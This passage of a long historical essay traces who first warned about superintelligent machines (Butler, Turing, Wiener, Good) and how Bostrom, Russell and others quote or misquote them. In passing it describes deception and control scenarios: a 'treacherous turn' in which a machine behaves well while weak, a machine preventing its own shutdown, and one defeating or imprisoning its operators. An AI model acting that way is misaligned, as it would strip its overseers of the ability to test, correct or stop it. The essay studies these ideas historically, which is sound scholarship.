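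Wei Dai, a computer engineer and regular contributor, doubted that the post had been worth the time. He thought most readers had no strong interest in history for its own sake, and that knowing who first had an idea did little to show what people should do now. Muehlhauser answered that assistants had done most of the work. He said history gives a more accurate picture of how many people were involved, which can reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and the habit of revering whoever brings good information. It could also help estimate how often people reach such conclusions independently. He had hoped to find a good idea that was new to him, but did not.

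Forum commenters had complained that the previous post, *AI Risk and Opportunity: Humanity's Efforts So Far*, treated Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson as heroes, like figures in a school history book. The timeline answers that complaint fairly well, because a reader who sees Good worrying about machines' aims in 1959 will not think that Yudkowsky invented the subject. The claim about independence is harder to accept, because dates alone cannot show whether two people reached an idea separately, and the timeline does not record who had read whom. Turing's sentence, before Muehlhauser cut it, showed that Turing had read Butler.

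A wiki article on the same site, *History of AI risk thought*, summarises Muehlhauser's series. It begins with Butler's 1863 letter, which it describes as the "first registered" thought that machine intelligence might threaten humanity, and says that science-fiction writers then picked up the idea. Muehlhauser had called his timeline incomplete and had not shown that Čapek took anything from Butler.

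## The lineage in Bostrom's Superintelligence (2014) and Russell's Human Compatible (2019)

Two years after Muehlhauser posted his timeline, the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought Good's paragraph to a much wider public in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues that a machine far more intelligent than people could become so powerful that our future would depend on what it did, and that we may get only one chance to control it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) thought the book may have helped to provoke the public warnings of Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates. Russell's *Human Compatible* followed in 2019.

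Bostrom and Russell largely agree about the danger, but Bostrom writes that the pioneers of AI mostly overlooked it, while Russell names several distinguished early figures who saw it.

### Good in the text, Wiener in a note

Bostrom opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to find an owl's egg and raise an owl to help them build nests. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, asks whether they should learn to tame owls first, but the flock flies off to look for an egg. Bostrom dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

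In the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, a history of AI, Bostrom compares progress to a train that may pass through human-level intelligence without stopping. He says Good "might have been the first to enunciate the essential aspects of this scenario" and quotes Good's 1965 paragraph, from its definition of the ultraintelligent machine to its condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He then says that AI's founders for the most part did not consider that their work might involve risk. In the next sentence he drops "for the most part" and writes that they gave "no lip service" to any safety concern.

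Bostrom lists the exceptions in an endnote more than 250 pages later. He names Wiener first and quotes his sentence about the purpose put into the machine, including the condition that the machine acts too fast for people to intervene. He then names Edward Fredkin, for worries he expressed in an interview described in McCorduck's *Machines Who Think*; Good, for papers from 1970 and 1982; and Minsky, for his 1984 afterword to Vinge's novel *True Names*.

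Bostrom says that Wiener had "some qualms", which is too mild. The summary line under the title of Wiener's article warns that learning machines may develop "unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers", and one of his examples ends with the ruin of a country. Putting Wiener in a note matters more than the wording, because a reader who skips the notes will finish the chapter believing that almost nobody near the early field raised the subject. The index has no entry for Wiener.

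Bostrom's date for Good is also too late. He writes that Good was writing about the risks "by 1970", but the timeline by Muehlhauser (lukeprog on LessWrong) lists Good raising them in 1959. Bostrom thanks Muehlhauser for especially detailed comments on the book. The timeline also includes the two later papers by Good in Bostrom's note, for nearly the same points. One of these points is leaving the machine to work out ethics, which Bostrom compares to his own proposal of "indirect normativity", in which people specify how the machine should find its values rather than the values themselves. Bostrom may have followed up Muehlhauser's references, but he could have found Good's papers on his own, and it would be odd for him to use the timeline and leave out the 1959 entry.

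### Whether Good came first

Bostrom was right to hedge with "might have been". A collection of quotations tagged *superintelligence* includes a sentence from Good's 1951 review of a book by Hartree, the physicist whose work Turing had listed in the bibliography of his *Mind* paper. Good writes that a machine would probably go from being our intellectual inferior to our superior "if the machine could do its own programming". The review appeared in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*, so it is probably the 1951 article that Good later cited for the word "explosive". Good's idea therefore began fourteen years before the passage Bostrom quotes.

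In the same year, Turing predicted in his '51 Society talk that thinking machines would soon outstrip us, which is very close to Bostrom's image of a train passing through the station. Good's sentence about programming describes how a machine might cross the threshold but does not mention machines that design their successors. Turing's claim to the idea that machines would not stop at our level is therefore about as strong as Good's. Good has a stronger claim to the intelligence explosion, with its chain of ever better designers.

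Bostrom doesn't mention either of Turing's 1951 talks. His bibliography lists only Turing's 1950 *Mind* paper, which he uses for the idea of educating a child machine. So Turing appears in *Superintelligence* as a source of ideas for making intelligent machines, not warnings about them. Butler is missing from the bibliography and the index.

Bostrom also separates von Neumann and Good, whom Vinge had put together. He keeps Good's paragraph in the main text but puts Ulam's recollection of von Neumann in a note on economic growth. This fits Vinge's opinion that von Neumann was thinking of ordinary progress. Bostrom calls Vinge's essay "seminal" but avoids the word "singularity", which he thinks has picked up too many vague and utopian associations.

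In a note on chess, Bostrom quotes a later and much less accurate prediction by Good, who wrote in 1976 that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of ultraintelligence. Programs reached that strength but could do little except play chess.

Good's influence on the argument of *Superintelligence* is hard to measure. Bostrom says that his definition of superintelligence is very similar to Good's, and about half the book concerns how to keep such a machine under control, the question behind Good's docility proviso. One difficulty he raises is the "treacherous turn", in which a machine that aims to escape control has a reason to behave well while it is still weak, so its docility in tests is poor evidence that it will stay docile. Good had made docility the condition for a happy outcome without discussing how to check it.

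The index has one page number for Good and twelve entries for Yudkowsky. Goertzel found that nearly all the core ideas of *Superintelligence* had appeared in Yudkowsky's writing before or at about the same time. He compares Bostrom to Chalmers, who rigorously stated arguments that Vinge and Kurzweil had made more casually. He admits that this isn't quite fair to Bostrom, who added many detailed ideas.

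### Good and Turing in Human Compatible

Russell quotes one more sentence of Good's paragraph than Bostrom does, in which Good remarks how seldom anyone makes the point outside science fiction. That sentence would have been useful to Bostrom because it shows that Good had noticed the neglect as early as 1965.

Russell calls Good's paragraph a staple of any discussion of superintelligent AI and adds that "the caveats at the end are usually left out". This is true of the extract from Barrat's book published on Gizmodo, which stops at "need ever make", and of Russell's own slides from 2013 and later. But Vinge, Russell's textbook and Bostrom all print the proviso. Russell's claim therefore seems to fit talks and short extracts better than the best-known books and essays.

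Russell strengthens Good's argument by pointing out that a machine pursuing almost any objective has a reason to improve its own hardware and software, so it would probably do so if it could. He compares the process to a chemical explosion, in which each reaction releases enough energy to set off more than one other. But he allows that returns to intelligence might diminish until the process peters out, and he sees "no obvious way to prove" that the explosion Good called unquestionable must happen.

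Russell says that if self-improvement has diminishing returns, people could not build a superintelligence either, because they would stop making progress even sooner than a machine already cleverer than they are. This doesn't remove the problem of control, since machines might still get well above human ability before they stopped improving.

Russell next considers an intelligence explosion that begins before people can control machines that are only slightly superhuman. He thinks there would be no time left to learn. He calls this Bostrom's "hard takeoff", in which a machine's intelligence rises astronomically in days or weeks, though Bostrom's usual term is "fast takeoff". "In Turing's words," he adds, this is "certainly something which can give us anxiety."

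Turing did say this in his Third Programme talk, but about a danger he placed somewhere in the next thousand years. Russell leaves out this time scale, as Wilks's lecture did, and so makes Turing seem worried about a crisis that takes weeks.

Russell again quotes only part of the talk when he discusses the off switch. He says that Turing himself speculates that we might "keep the machines in a subservient position" by turning off the power at strategic moments. In the talk, these words follow "Even if we could", and Turing ends the sentence by saying that we should still feel greatly humbled as a species. He meant that our pride would suffer even if the switch worked, but without "Even if" he seems to offer the switch as a remedy. Russell mentions that he has quoted the passage earlier in the book, so a reader who starts at the beginning is less likely to be misled than one who opens the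 book at the section on switching machines off.

Russell's argument against relying on an off switch is sound whether or not Turing believed in the switch. A superintelligent machine will have thought of the possibility of being switched off and taken steps to prevent it. It will do this even without a wish to live, because it is pursuing the objective that people gave it and knows that it will fail if somebody switches it off.

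### Butler, Wiener and the quarrel over experts

Russell relates his early authors to two problems. The first, which he calls the gorilla problem, is that people might come to depend on cleverer machines for their survival, as gorillas now depend on people. Bostrom makes the same comparison in his preface. The second, the King Midas problem, is that people may give a machine an objective that leaves out something they care about, and the machine may achieve it. It is named after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then could not eat.

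Butler and Turing wrote about what Russell calls the gorilla problem, and Wiener, who compared machines to fairy-tale magic that grants wishes literally, wrote about the Midas problem. Russell argues that solving the Midas problem also solves the gorilla problem, because machines whose objectives match people's never come into conflict with them. People then don't have to defeat or forbid the machines. Wiener's concern is therefore more useful to Russell than Butler's.

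Russell uses *Erewhon* mainly as an example of a bad debate. In a section on tribalism, he says the Erewhonians split too early into "pro-machinists", who think the risk minimal or nonexistent, and "anti-machinists", who think it insuperable unless people destroy every machine. Neither side tries to work out how people could keep control. He compares this with the disputes over nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Advisers to the British prime minister David Cameron met Russell in 2016 and were worried that the debate on AI would go the same way.

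The comparison is good, but Russell makes Butler's anti-machinists more extreme than they are. Only the 1863 newspaper letter calls for destroying every machine. Russell seems to have merged the letter with *Erewhon*, as writers often do when they know Butler mainly as the first person to fear machines.

Russell also uses Good, Turing and Wiener to show that informed people have worried about AI. He quotes several attempts to dismiss the worry as ignorance. David Kenny, a vice-president of IBM, told the US Congress that people who do the science of machine intelligence know that the technology does not support "fear-mongering". *Popular Science* ran an article headed "Bill Gates Fears AI, but AI Researchers Know Better". According to Russell, all four researchers it relied on had said in their interviews that the long-term safety of AI was an important issue.

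Russell objects that such replies attack the speakers and not their arguments. He also answers them on their own terms, saying it would be implausible to call Turing, Good, Wiener and Minsky unqualified to discuss AI. He returns to the point in describing the Luddite Award, which the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, gave for 2015 to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse". He finds it odd to define "Luddite" so that it includes Turing, Wiener and Minsky.

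Listing experts works well as a reply to the charge of ignorance, but it gives little reason to think the danger is real, because qualified people can be wrong, as Good was about chess. Butler is in neither list, and a satirical novelist would not help show that experts take the subject seriously.

These histories have often cited Moravec as evidence of the danger, though he did not mean to warn of it. *Human Compatible* treats him as an opponent. Russell quotes his prediction that cyberspace will be full of "unhuman superminds" whose affairs are to human concerns as ours are to those of bacteria. He calls Moravec's attitude resignation and says it is probably the worst possible response. In Russell's view, value comes from conscious experience, so a world of superminds in which nobody is conscious would contain nothing of value.

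### Overlooked or foreseen

Bostrom and Russell both quote the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI began as a field. Its organisers planned to find out how machines could use language, solve problems that only people could then solve, and "improve themselves". They were aiming at self-improving machines nearly a decade before Good's paragraph, and in this passage they express no concern about what such machines might do. Bostrom quotes the proposal to show the organisers' optimism, and Russell to say that the work took much longer than a summer. Neither points out how close the organisers had come to Good's idea.

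Bostrom also cites two predictions in his notes as evidence of optimism. In 1965, the year of Good's paragraph, the economist and AI researcher Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. In 1967 Minsky wrote that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. Four notes later, Bostrom lists Minsky among the exceptions who worried, for what he wrote in 1984, which suggests that at least one pioneer began to worry only late in his career. Bostrom also lists Fredkin among the worried, but Russell quotes him in his slides as fairly relaxed about human extinction.

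Much of the disagreement depends on who counts as a pioneer. Turing died in 1954, before the field had a name. Wiener's field was cybernetics, and Good was a statistician. Of the four experts Russell names, only Minsky was at Dartmouth. Bostrom is mostly right if the pioneers are the Dartmouth group and their students, but if they are the first people to think hard about intelligent machines, Russell is right that some of them saw the danger.

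Russell accepts much of Bostrom's account in his own first chapter, where he writes that the field had always aimed at human-level or superhuman AI with "little or no consideration" of what would happen if it succeeded. Later he approvingly quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's claim that AI researchers had raised the issue "from the very beginning". Both statements can be true if a few researchers raised the issue and hardly anybody took it up.

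Bostrom's "no lip service" is too strong even for the people in his own endnote. Russell is right that Turing, Good and Wiener were qualified to speak on the subject, but a reader may take this to mean that all three urged caution, and only Wiener clearly did. Good wanted the machine built early, and Turing was partly joking.

Bostrom and Russell each chose the history that suited his case. Bostrom wanted to persuade readers that they could not safely ignore superintelligence, and a record of neglect explained why the work remained to be done. Russell was answering people who treated the worry as a fad among outsiders, so he needed eminent predecessors. Both also turned the "last" in Good's phrase "the last invention" into a threat. Good meant that people would not need to make another. Bostrom kept that sense in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where he wrote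 that superintelligence "may be the last invention humans ever need to make", but he left out Good's proviso. By 2014 he was calling the control of superintelligence "probably the last challenge we will ever face", and Russell had told a London audience in 2013 that success in AI might be the last event in human history. Neither credits these lines to Good, but both knew his paragraph well.

### The first book with all four

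Among the best-known books on AI risk, *Human Compatible* is the most likely to have been the first to present Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good all as people who saw the problem of control. *Superintelligence* leaves out Butler, and Dyson wrote about a global mind that he did not mainly fear. A less famous book may have brought the four together earlier, and Barrat's 2013 book is an obvious one to check.

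Even Russell doesn't present the standard lineage of Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good as a group. Butler appears in his discussion of public quarrels, and the other three appear with Minsky in his defence of expert opinion.

Readers of both books have shortened the history further. The online *Superintelligence Reading Group*'s summary of Bostrom's first chapter says that early predictions "rarely considered" whether AI would pose a risk. That is more accurate than "no lip service", but it names none of the exceptions. *Computer Says Go*, Naughton's review of *Human Compatible* for the *Literary Review*, traces the book's central question back "at least to 1965" and to Good, and keeps Good's proviso. The warnings by Butler, Turing and Wiener are all older than that, but the review mentions Turing only to introduce Good as one of his colleagues.

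## What was cut from Good's passage on the last invention

Naughton's review, Bostrom's book, and Russell and Norvig's textbook all quote Good as far as his condition that the machine be docile. Other writers stop sooner, and few print the whole paragraph, though it has only five sentences. The paragraph opens the second section of Good's monograph, on page 33, two pages after the sentence about the survival of man.

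### The paragraph step by step

Good starts by defining a machine that outdoes every person at every intellectual activity. He then says it could design better machines, which would lead to an intelligence explosion, and cites items 22, 34 and 44 from his reference list in brackets. In the next sentence, he says this machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to control it. He ends by calling it curious that "this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction", and says that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

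Good's argument depends heavily on the definition. A machine that beat every chess master but could not design a bridge would not qualify. If a machine is better than every engineer at engineering, it follows that it can improve on what engineers have built, including itself. The explosion follows less directly, which is why Chalmers and Yudkowsky later tried to supply the missing steps.

Good's proviso is strange because it requires the machine to tell people how to control it. The machine would have to be cooperative before anyone could control it.

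"This point" is also ambiguous. Good's next two paragraphs suggest that he means the explosion, though a reader who has just met the proviso may think he is complaining that only novelists worry about control. He discusses a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job, and replies that the machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. He then turns to B. V. Bowden, the editor of an early book on computers, who said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good takes this as proof that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. He thinks that anyone who could build a machine with ordinary human intelligence could probably get an ultraintelligent one for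 twice the money.

### Three references to himself

Most people who quote the paragraph remove its three bracketed references, usually without marking the omission. All three are to Good's own work, which fits his remark that the point seldom appears outside science fiction. Item 22 is his 1951 review of Hartree's book, item 34 is a 1959 report for IBM, and item 44 is his 1962 essay "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence".

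Good's plainest statement of what was at stake is in his IBM report, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), which prints a lecture he gave in Yorktown Heights, New York, on 17 December 1958. Most of it assesses the perceptron, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's design for a machine that learns to recognise shapes through a network of artificial nerve cells. Near the end, Good imagines a machine, costing perhaps 100 million dollars, that is good enough to design a better one. At that point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He predicts that machines will take over every problem of science and technology, and that nobody will need to work. He says that whether this leads to Utopia or extermination will depend on how the machines handle the problem, and he advises giving them the right aim.

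The extract in Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), ends there, but Good has one more paragraph. He thinks that no mechanical brain will be really useful until it is close to a "critical size". If so, people will go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore wants researchers to work on simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. Good valued extra time in 1959, but the monograph opens by calling for early construction.

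Good also writes in the report that Wiener told him that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had based their famous mathematical model of nerve cells on Wiener's unpublished work. The two men's contact is easy to miss because Good mentions Wiener neither in the 1962 essay nor in the monograph's references. The conversation that Good records was about nerve cells, so it is no evidence that they discussed the aims of machines. But because they had been in touch, nobody can assume that they reached their similar warnings independently. Good gave his lecture a year and ten days before Wiener gave the one that became his *Science* article.

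The wording of the 1962 essay is closer to the famous paragraph. In it, Good says that an "explosive development in science" would "unquestionably" come, and explains in a note that by "explosive" he means far faster than has ever occurred before in any science. In the monograph, the explosion is in intelligence instead. The essay also sets conditions. The machines could make useful political and economic suggestions if they were "properly 'motivated'", and there should sooner or later be only one of them, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, Good expects the two machines to meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to join together.

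Good was partly enjoying himself. Reference 44 is to an essay in *The Scientist Speculates* (Good, Mayne and Maynard Smith, 1962), which is subtitled "An Anthology of Partly-Baked Ideas", and the intelligence explosion had been one of those ideas.

### 1964, 1965 or 1966

The monograph's date varies because Good developed it over several years, from talks in 1962 and 1963 to a draft he amended in 1964. The blogger at flyingpenguin calls it "Good 1964", after the year of the amended draft. Virginia Tech, where Good taught from 1967, reissued three pages of it in 2005 and described them as reprinted from volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, "©1965". Another catalogue entry gives 1966.

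A book with a 1965 copyright may have reached libraries in 1966, which would explain both dates, though neither record confirms this. The one-year difference matters little because the work and page numbers are the same. Treating the publication date as the date of the idea is a more serious mistake. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, a Gizmodo extract from his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, Barrat writes that IBM asked Good to evaluate the perceptron in 1960, and that the intelligence explosion "was born" two years later in Good's talks. But the IBM lecture, which mentions an "explosion", dates from 1958. Barrat was relying on a 1996 interview with Good, and either of them may have misremembered.

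### Stopping at "need ever make"

Barrat thinks that two important ideas, the opening sentence about the survival of man and the proviso, "almost always get left out" when people quote Good. He is right that the opening sentence is usually missing, but less so about the proviso. Vinge had kept it, though he joined a later sentence to it.

Barrat complains about cuts to Good's paragraph but does not quote all of it himself. He first quotes it as far as "need ever make" and ends with an ellipsis. Two paragraphs later he restores the proviso and emphasises it. He says the proviso completes the last sentence of the paragraph, but Good's two sentences about science fiction come after it. Barrat also drops the bracketed references without marking the omission.

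MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* ends the quotation with a full stop after "need ever make", where Good has a comma, with no sign that anything is missing. The proviso about control was probably left out because the quotation answers the question "What is the intelligence explosion?", which doesn't require it, rather than from any wish to mislead. The omission is still surprising, since MIRI is concerned with the risks of superhuman machines. Quotation sites such as organism.earth stop at the same place.

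Readers did not always copy the proviso after it was restored in print. The course page at Roanoke College takes its quotations from Barrat's book, yet it still breaks off at "need ever make", with an ellipsis. It also includes Barrat's comment on the missing clause, that control "isn't a given" and that the machine will have to tell us how to achieve it. In another quotation on the page, Good says that such machines "could even make useful political and economic suggestions", and an ellipsis replaces another of his conditions, the words "properly 'motivated'" from the 1962 essay. This second cut may be Barrat's or the page's.

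Without the proviso, Good appears to promise that people can build the machine and then stop inventing, whatever the machine is like. Read on its own, this is more cheerful than what he wrote. In a book about danger, however, readers who pass over "need" may take the same words as a prediction that humanity will not survive the machine, which is a much darker warning than the one that was cut. The subtitle of Barrat's book, *Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, encourages this reading, and the headline on the extract goes further, changing Good's phrase to "the last thing we ever invent".

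Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in the text on Bookmate, for example, quotes Good as far as the proviso. This does far less harm than stopping before it, since it omits only Good's surprise that so few people had discussed the subject and his debt to science fiction.

Even a full quotation can be misread. The post on flyingpenguin quotes the whole paragraph, including its references and both sentences about science fiction. But its author claims that Good treats intelligence as "entirely zero sum", quoting him as saying that "man would be left far behind". Good wrote that the intelligence of man would be left behind, which is a statement about ability and leaves open what becomes of people. The blogger has a stronger point about "docile", a word that reminds him of men who feared educated women and of colonial powers that kept their subjects ignorant. In the same section, Good wondered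 whether a machine might feel pain and whether it would be right to dismantle an obsolete one, but he did not ask whether a machine that could suffer ought to be docile.

### Leaving out the survival of man

Good's paper opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Leaving this sentence out is not a cut in the same sense, because it is in the introduction on page 31 and the quoted paragraph is on page 33. But the omission changes what readers think Good wanted. Without the opening sentence, the proviso is the only hint of his attitude, and he seems to be warning people about a danger he had thought of. In the opening sentence, he treats the lack of such a machine as the threat.

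Good does not explain in the introduction why survival depends on the machine. Barrat says Good felt people faced so many complex problems, including the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, that only better thinking could save them. This is a reasonable guess, but the list of problems is Barrat's. In the monograph, Good says the machine would give the human race "a good chance of surviving indefinitely" and might solve problems created by "microbes and men". The nuclear danger fits better with the 1962 essay, which describes a single machine under the United Nations. Barrat also reports that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

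Cutting only the proviso makes Good seem an enthusiast who saw no difficulty, while cutting only the opening sentence makes him seem a worried forecaster. Quotations that run only from the definition to "need ever make" omit both. In them, Good predicts an intelligence explosion without saying whether it would be welcome, so readers have to take his opinion from whoever is quoting him.

Readers also find the monograph through its abstracts, which differ just as much. The one in Virginia Tech's catalogue is Good's own introduction, so it starts with the survival of man but doesn't reach the intelligence explosion, the last invention or the proviso about control. The abstract in the entry that dates the work to 1966 keeps the definition of an ultraintelligent machine and the idea that it could design better machines, then turns to the theory of the brain. A researcher who read only that abstract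 would have no reason to connect the work with human survival or human control.

Toon (2016), in *Can machines become more intelligent than man?*, quotes both the opening sentence and the proviso but doesn't discuss the proviso. Nigel Toon wrote the post for Graphcore, a company that makes AI chips, the day before the hundredth anniversary of Good's birth. He concludes that Good "fundamentally believed" that computers and their successors would benefit humanity, and praises him for expecting machines with large networks working in parallel. A hopeful reading of Good is more useful to a company selling such hardware, and much in the monograph supports that reading.

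### A value of uncertain sign

A few paragraphs after the famous passage, Good estimates what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth. C. F. Carter had put the value to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes at no less than 100,000 million pounds. Good suggests that the machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He doubts that anyone would provide more than about a thousandth of a Keynes, or 100 million pounds, to build it. On these figures the machine would be worth a thousand million times the money provided, so he thinks the money would be well spent even if success were very unlikely.

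But Good also says that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative, and mentions "the opposite possibility, that the human race will become redundant". This weakens his calculation, since even a small stake isn't worth risking if the result may be a loss as enormous as the hoped-for gain. He then predicts that people will fear and respect the machines, and perhaps even love them. "The sign is uncertain" would be a fairer short quotation from Good than the line about the last invention.

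Good also left out the proviso himself in his conclusions. He says there that it is more probable than not that someone will build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it will be "the last invention that man need make" because it will lead to an intelligence explosion. This partly excuses people who quote the shorter version. But he was summarising for readers who had already seen the proviso, while people who meet the sentence on a slide or a web page have not.

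### The association Good wanted

Five years later, Good wrote more about the danger in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), an article in the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*. He sorts computers into thirteen generations, the last five of which did not yet exist. He repeats that someone will probably build an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, emphasises both its promise and its dangers, and proposes an association to deal with the dangers. He also proposes "press-button peace", based on computerised cooperation between countries, which recalls his United Nations machine of 1962.

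In the passages that lukeprog reproduces, Good argues that even if the chance of such a machine arriving soon is small, the repercussions "would be so enormous, good or bad" that it isn't too early to consider them. He says he is raising the matter mainly because he hopes that people will have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980.

Good's view of what people must do had also changed. In 1959 he thought they should give the machines the right aim, while in the monograph their safety depended on the machine being docile enough to advise them. By 1970 he thought that a machine could defeat its operators through advice alone, and that if ridicule failed to silence its opponents, it could have them imprisoned or executed. He advised people to watch its motivation "if possible", conceding that they might fail. According to Toon, Good had by then advised Stanley Kubrick on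 *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which the computer HAL turns on the astronauts who plan to disconnect it.

Good thought there were worse outcomes than human extinction. He wrote that if unconscious machines replaced people, the machines' society would go on in a complex way but would be pointless, a "zombie world" with nobody there to be interested in it. He gave such a world a value of zero. He thought many human societies, in which most people lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, had been worth less than zero, and so were worse than the zombie world. Few writers who quote his warning would accept that comparison.

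At least one early writer combined Good's hope with his fear. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz, whom lukeprog quotes for a different point, wrote that the survival of man "may depend" on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, "or the ultraintelligent machine may take over and render the human race redundant". The first half repeats Good's opening sentence almost word for word, and Good had used "redundant" for the opposite possibility. Lukasiewicz changed "depends" to "may depend", which better fits the uncertainty about whether such a machine would help or harm humanity.

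## Where Turing's remark about machines taking control comes from

Turing never published his remark that we should have to expect machines to take control. It survives in typescripts of a talk called "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", so it was much harder to check than a quotation from Good's monograph, which readers could find in libraries from the mid-1960s onward.

### The argument that leads to the remark

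The remark is the last sentence of a talk in which Turing questions the common claim that "You cannot make a machine to think for you." He concedes that, because of Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof, any machine for testing mathematical statements must sometimes fail to give an answer where a mathematician could. But mathematicians make mistakes, and Turing thinks this comes with their ability to find new methods. So he proposes machines that make mistakes, sometimes say something new and interesting, and learn from experience.

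Most of the talk describes this learning. A schoolmaster who knows nothing about how the machine works teaches it English through a typewriter, and it spends its time on chess, Go and perhaps bridge. A mechanic keeps it running but may not teach it. The machine stores everything said to it or by it, and builds indexes to look up what it did in similar situations and how that turned out. The schoolmaster has two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. In time the machine would learn to recognise signs of his anger, and he would no longer need to "apply the cane".

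Turing also wants a random element, a tape of 0s and 1s that influences the machine's choices. An experimenter could help a machine develop by faking ten of these choices. Ten choices between two options can be made in 1024 ways, so about one machine in 1024 without this help would make the same ten by luck and develop as far.

Turing only then asks what would follow if "these machines" were a genuine possibility, meaning machines that a person has taught with rewards and punishments. A reader who knows only the last sentence is more likely to picture a machine with a fixed purpose, like those in Wiener's article. Turing doesn't say whether the schoolmaster's keys would still work on a machine that had surpassed its teacher, which is close to the question behind Good's docility proviso.

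### Three typescripts and several printings

King's College, Cambridge, has three copies of Turing's talk. One catalogue entry lists a typescript with pages numbered 1 to 10 and a second version, probably a carbon copy, with pages numbered 96 to 101. The later page numbers suggest that somebody typed the second version as part of a longer document. Another entry lists a six-sheet typescript that the cataloguers of 1977 and 1985 had not included. Both entries date the talk "c. 1951".

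The longer document may have been *Alan M. Turing*, a memoir by Turing's mother, Sara. In *A full listing of Turing's papers*, on the Alan Turing Home Page, Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges lists the memoir as a place where the talk appeared. Heffers of Cambridge published the memoir in 1959, according to *Turing Sources* on the same site, so the talk was in print 37 years before the 1996 version that Russell and Norvig cite. The memoir has a two-page chapter called "Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery" and an eight-page one called "Computing Machinery". The whole talk would fit only in the second.

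*Philosophia Mathematica* printed Turing's talk in 1996 to begin an occasional feature for documents "otherwise not readily available". The talk carries the note "Reprinted with permission", which is consistent with an earlier printing. The abstract ends with the idea that machines could eventually be more intelligent than humans, but doesn't mention control or Butler. The copyright notice names P. N. Furbank, Turing's friend and literary executor, who had published a book on Samuel Butler in 1948, the year he and Turing met.

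The talk was printed again in two books, *Machine Intelligence 15* in 1999 and *The Essential Turing*, Jack Copeland's collection, in 2004. Turing's *Collected Works* had omitted this talk, his Third Programme talk and a radio discussion of January 1952, so readers who relied on that edition missed all three of his later statements on thinking machines. The *Mind* paper, by contrast, was in a popular anthology by 1956 and has appeared in several others since.

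Because of this history, writers are likely to have taken Turing's remark from secondary sources. Before 1996, a writer who wanted it needed his mother's memoir, the archive or somebody else's quotation, and the quotation was usually the easiest to get. Vinge's essay and the first edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook both appeared before then. Good gave his IBM lecture before the memoir came out, so he cannot have taken the idea of an explosion from the printed talk, though he could have heard it from Turing. Writers today have less reason to rely on a quotation, because King's has put scans of the typescripts online.

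The printed versions also differ. In the 1996 text, intellectuals would have plenty to do "in trying, say, to keep one's intelligence up" to the machines' standard. In the 2004 text, they would also be "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say". "Say" means "for example" in the 1996 text and "speak" in the 2004 text. An author revising his own sentence would be unlikely to keep the word but change its meaning, so a typist may have skipped some words and someone may then have added commas to repair the sentence. The typescripts could show whether this happened. A writer who quotes "in trying, say" is probably using the 1996 text or something copied from it.

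### A lecture or a broadcast

King's describes the talk as a lecture to the '51 Society at Manchester, while Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's text, places it on the BBC programme of that name. Both may be describing the same event, since anyone who spoke on the programme was in a sense addressing the Society.

Turing's text doesn't settle the matter. He calls it a "paper" in his opening paragraph and never mentions listeners, a panel or the BBC. But its length would suit the programme. The BBC's *National Superiority and Inferiority* (1958), a later discussion in the series, lasted 45 minutes, so a talk as long as Turing's would have left about half an hour for the panel.

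Neither Turing's mother nor his biographer, Hodges, seems to know of such a broadcast. In the chapter *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012), from the reissue of her memoir, Sara Turing calls the Third Programme talk of May 1951 his "first broadcast" and describes the discussion of January 1952. Hodges also counts two broadcasts in the Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950*, and calls "A Heretical Theory" "another 1951 lecture". This is weak evidence against Copeland, because the programme came from the BBC's northern region and, at least in 1958, went out on the northern service, so people elsewhere could easily have missed it.

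The date is less certain than the books suggest. Coles and Smith (2006), in *The Fifty-One Society*, a study of the programme, say that the BBC first broadcast it on 1 November 1951. If Turing gave his talk on it, he did so after the Third Programme talk, and a 1951 date would have to fall in November or December. He died in June 1954, when the programme was probably still running, so he could have given the talk in 1952 or even later. Copeland keeps the "c." before 1951, but Muehlhauser's timeline and the textbook's fourth edition give the plain year. The BBC's Written Archives have transcripts of several programmes in the series. If they also have a transcript of Turing's talk, it would show when he spoke and who was on the panel.

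According to notes beside Turing's text on Fermat's Library, a website where readers annotate scientific papers, a discussion with Newman, Hilton and Polanyi followed the talk. Copeland says only that these three were among the regulars.

### The Third Programme talk of May 1951

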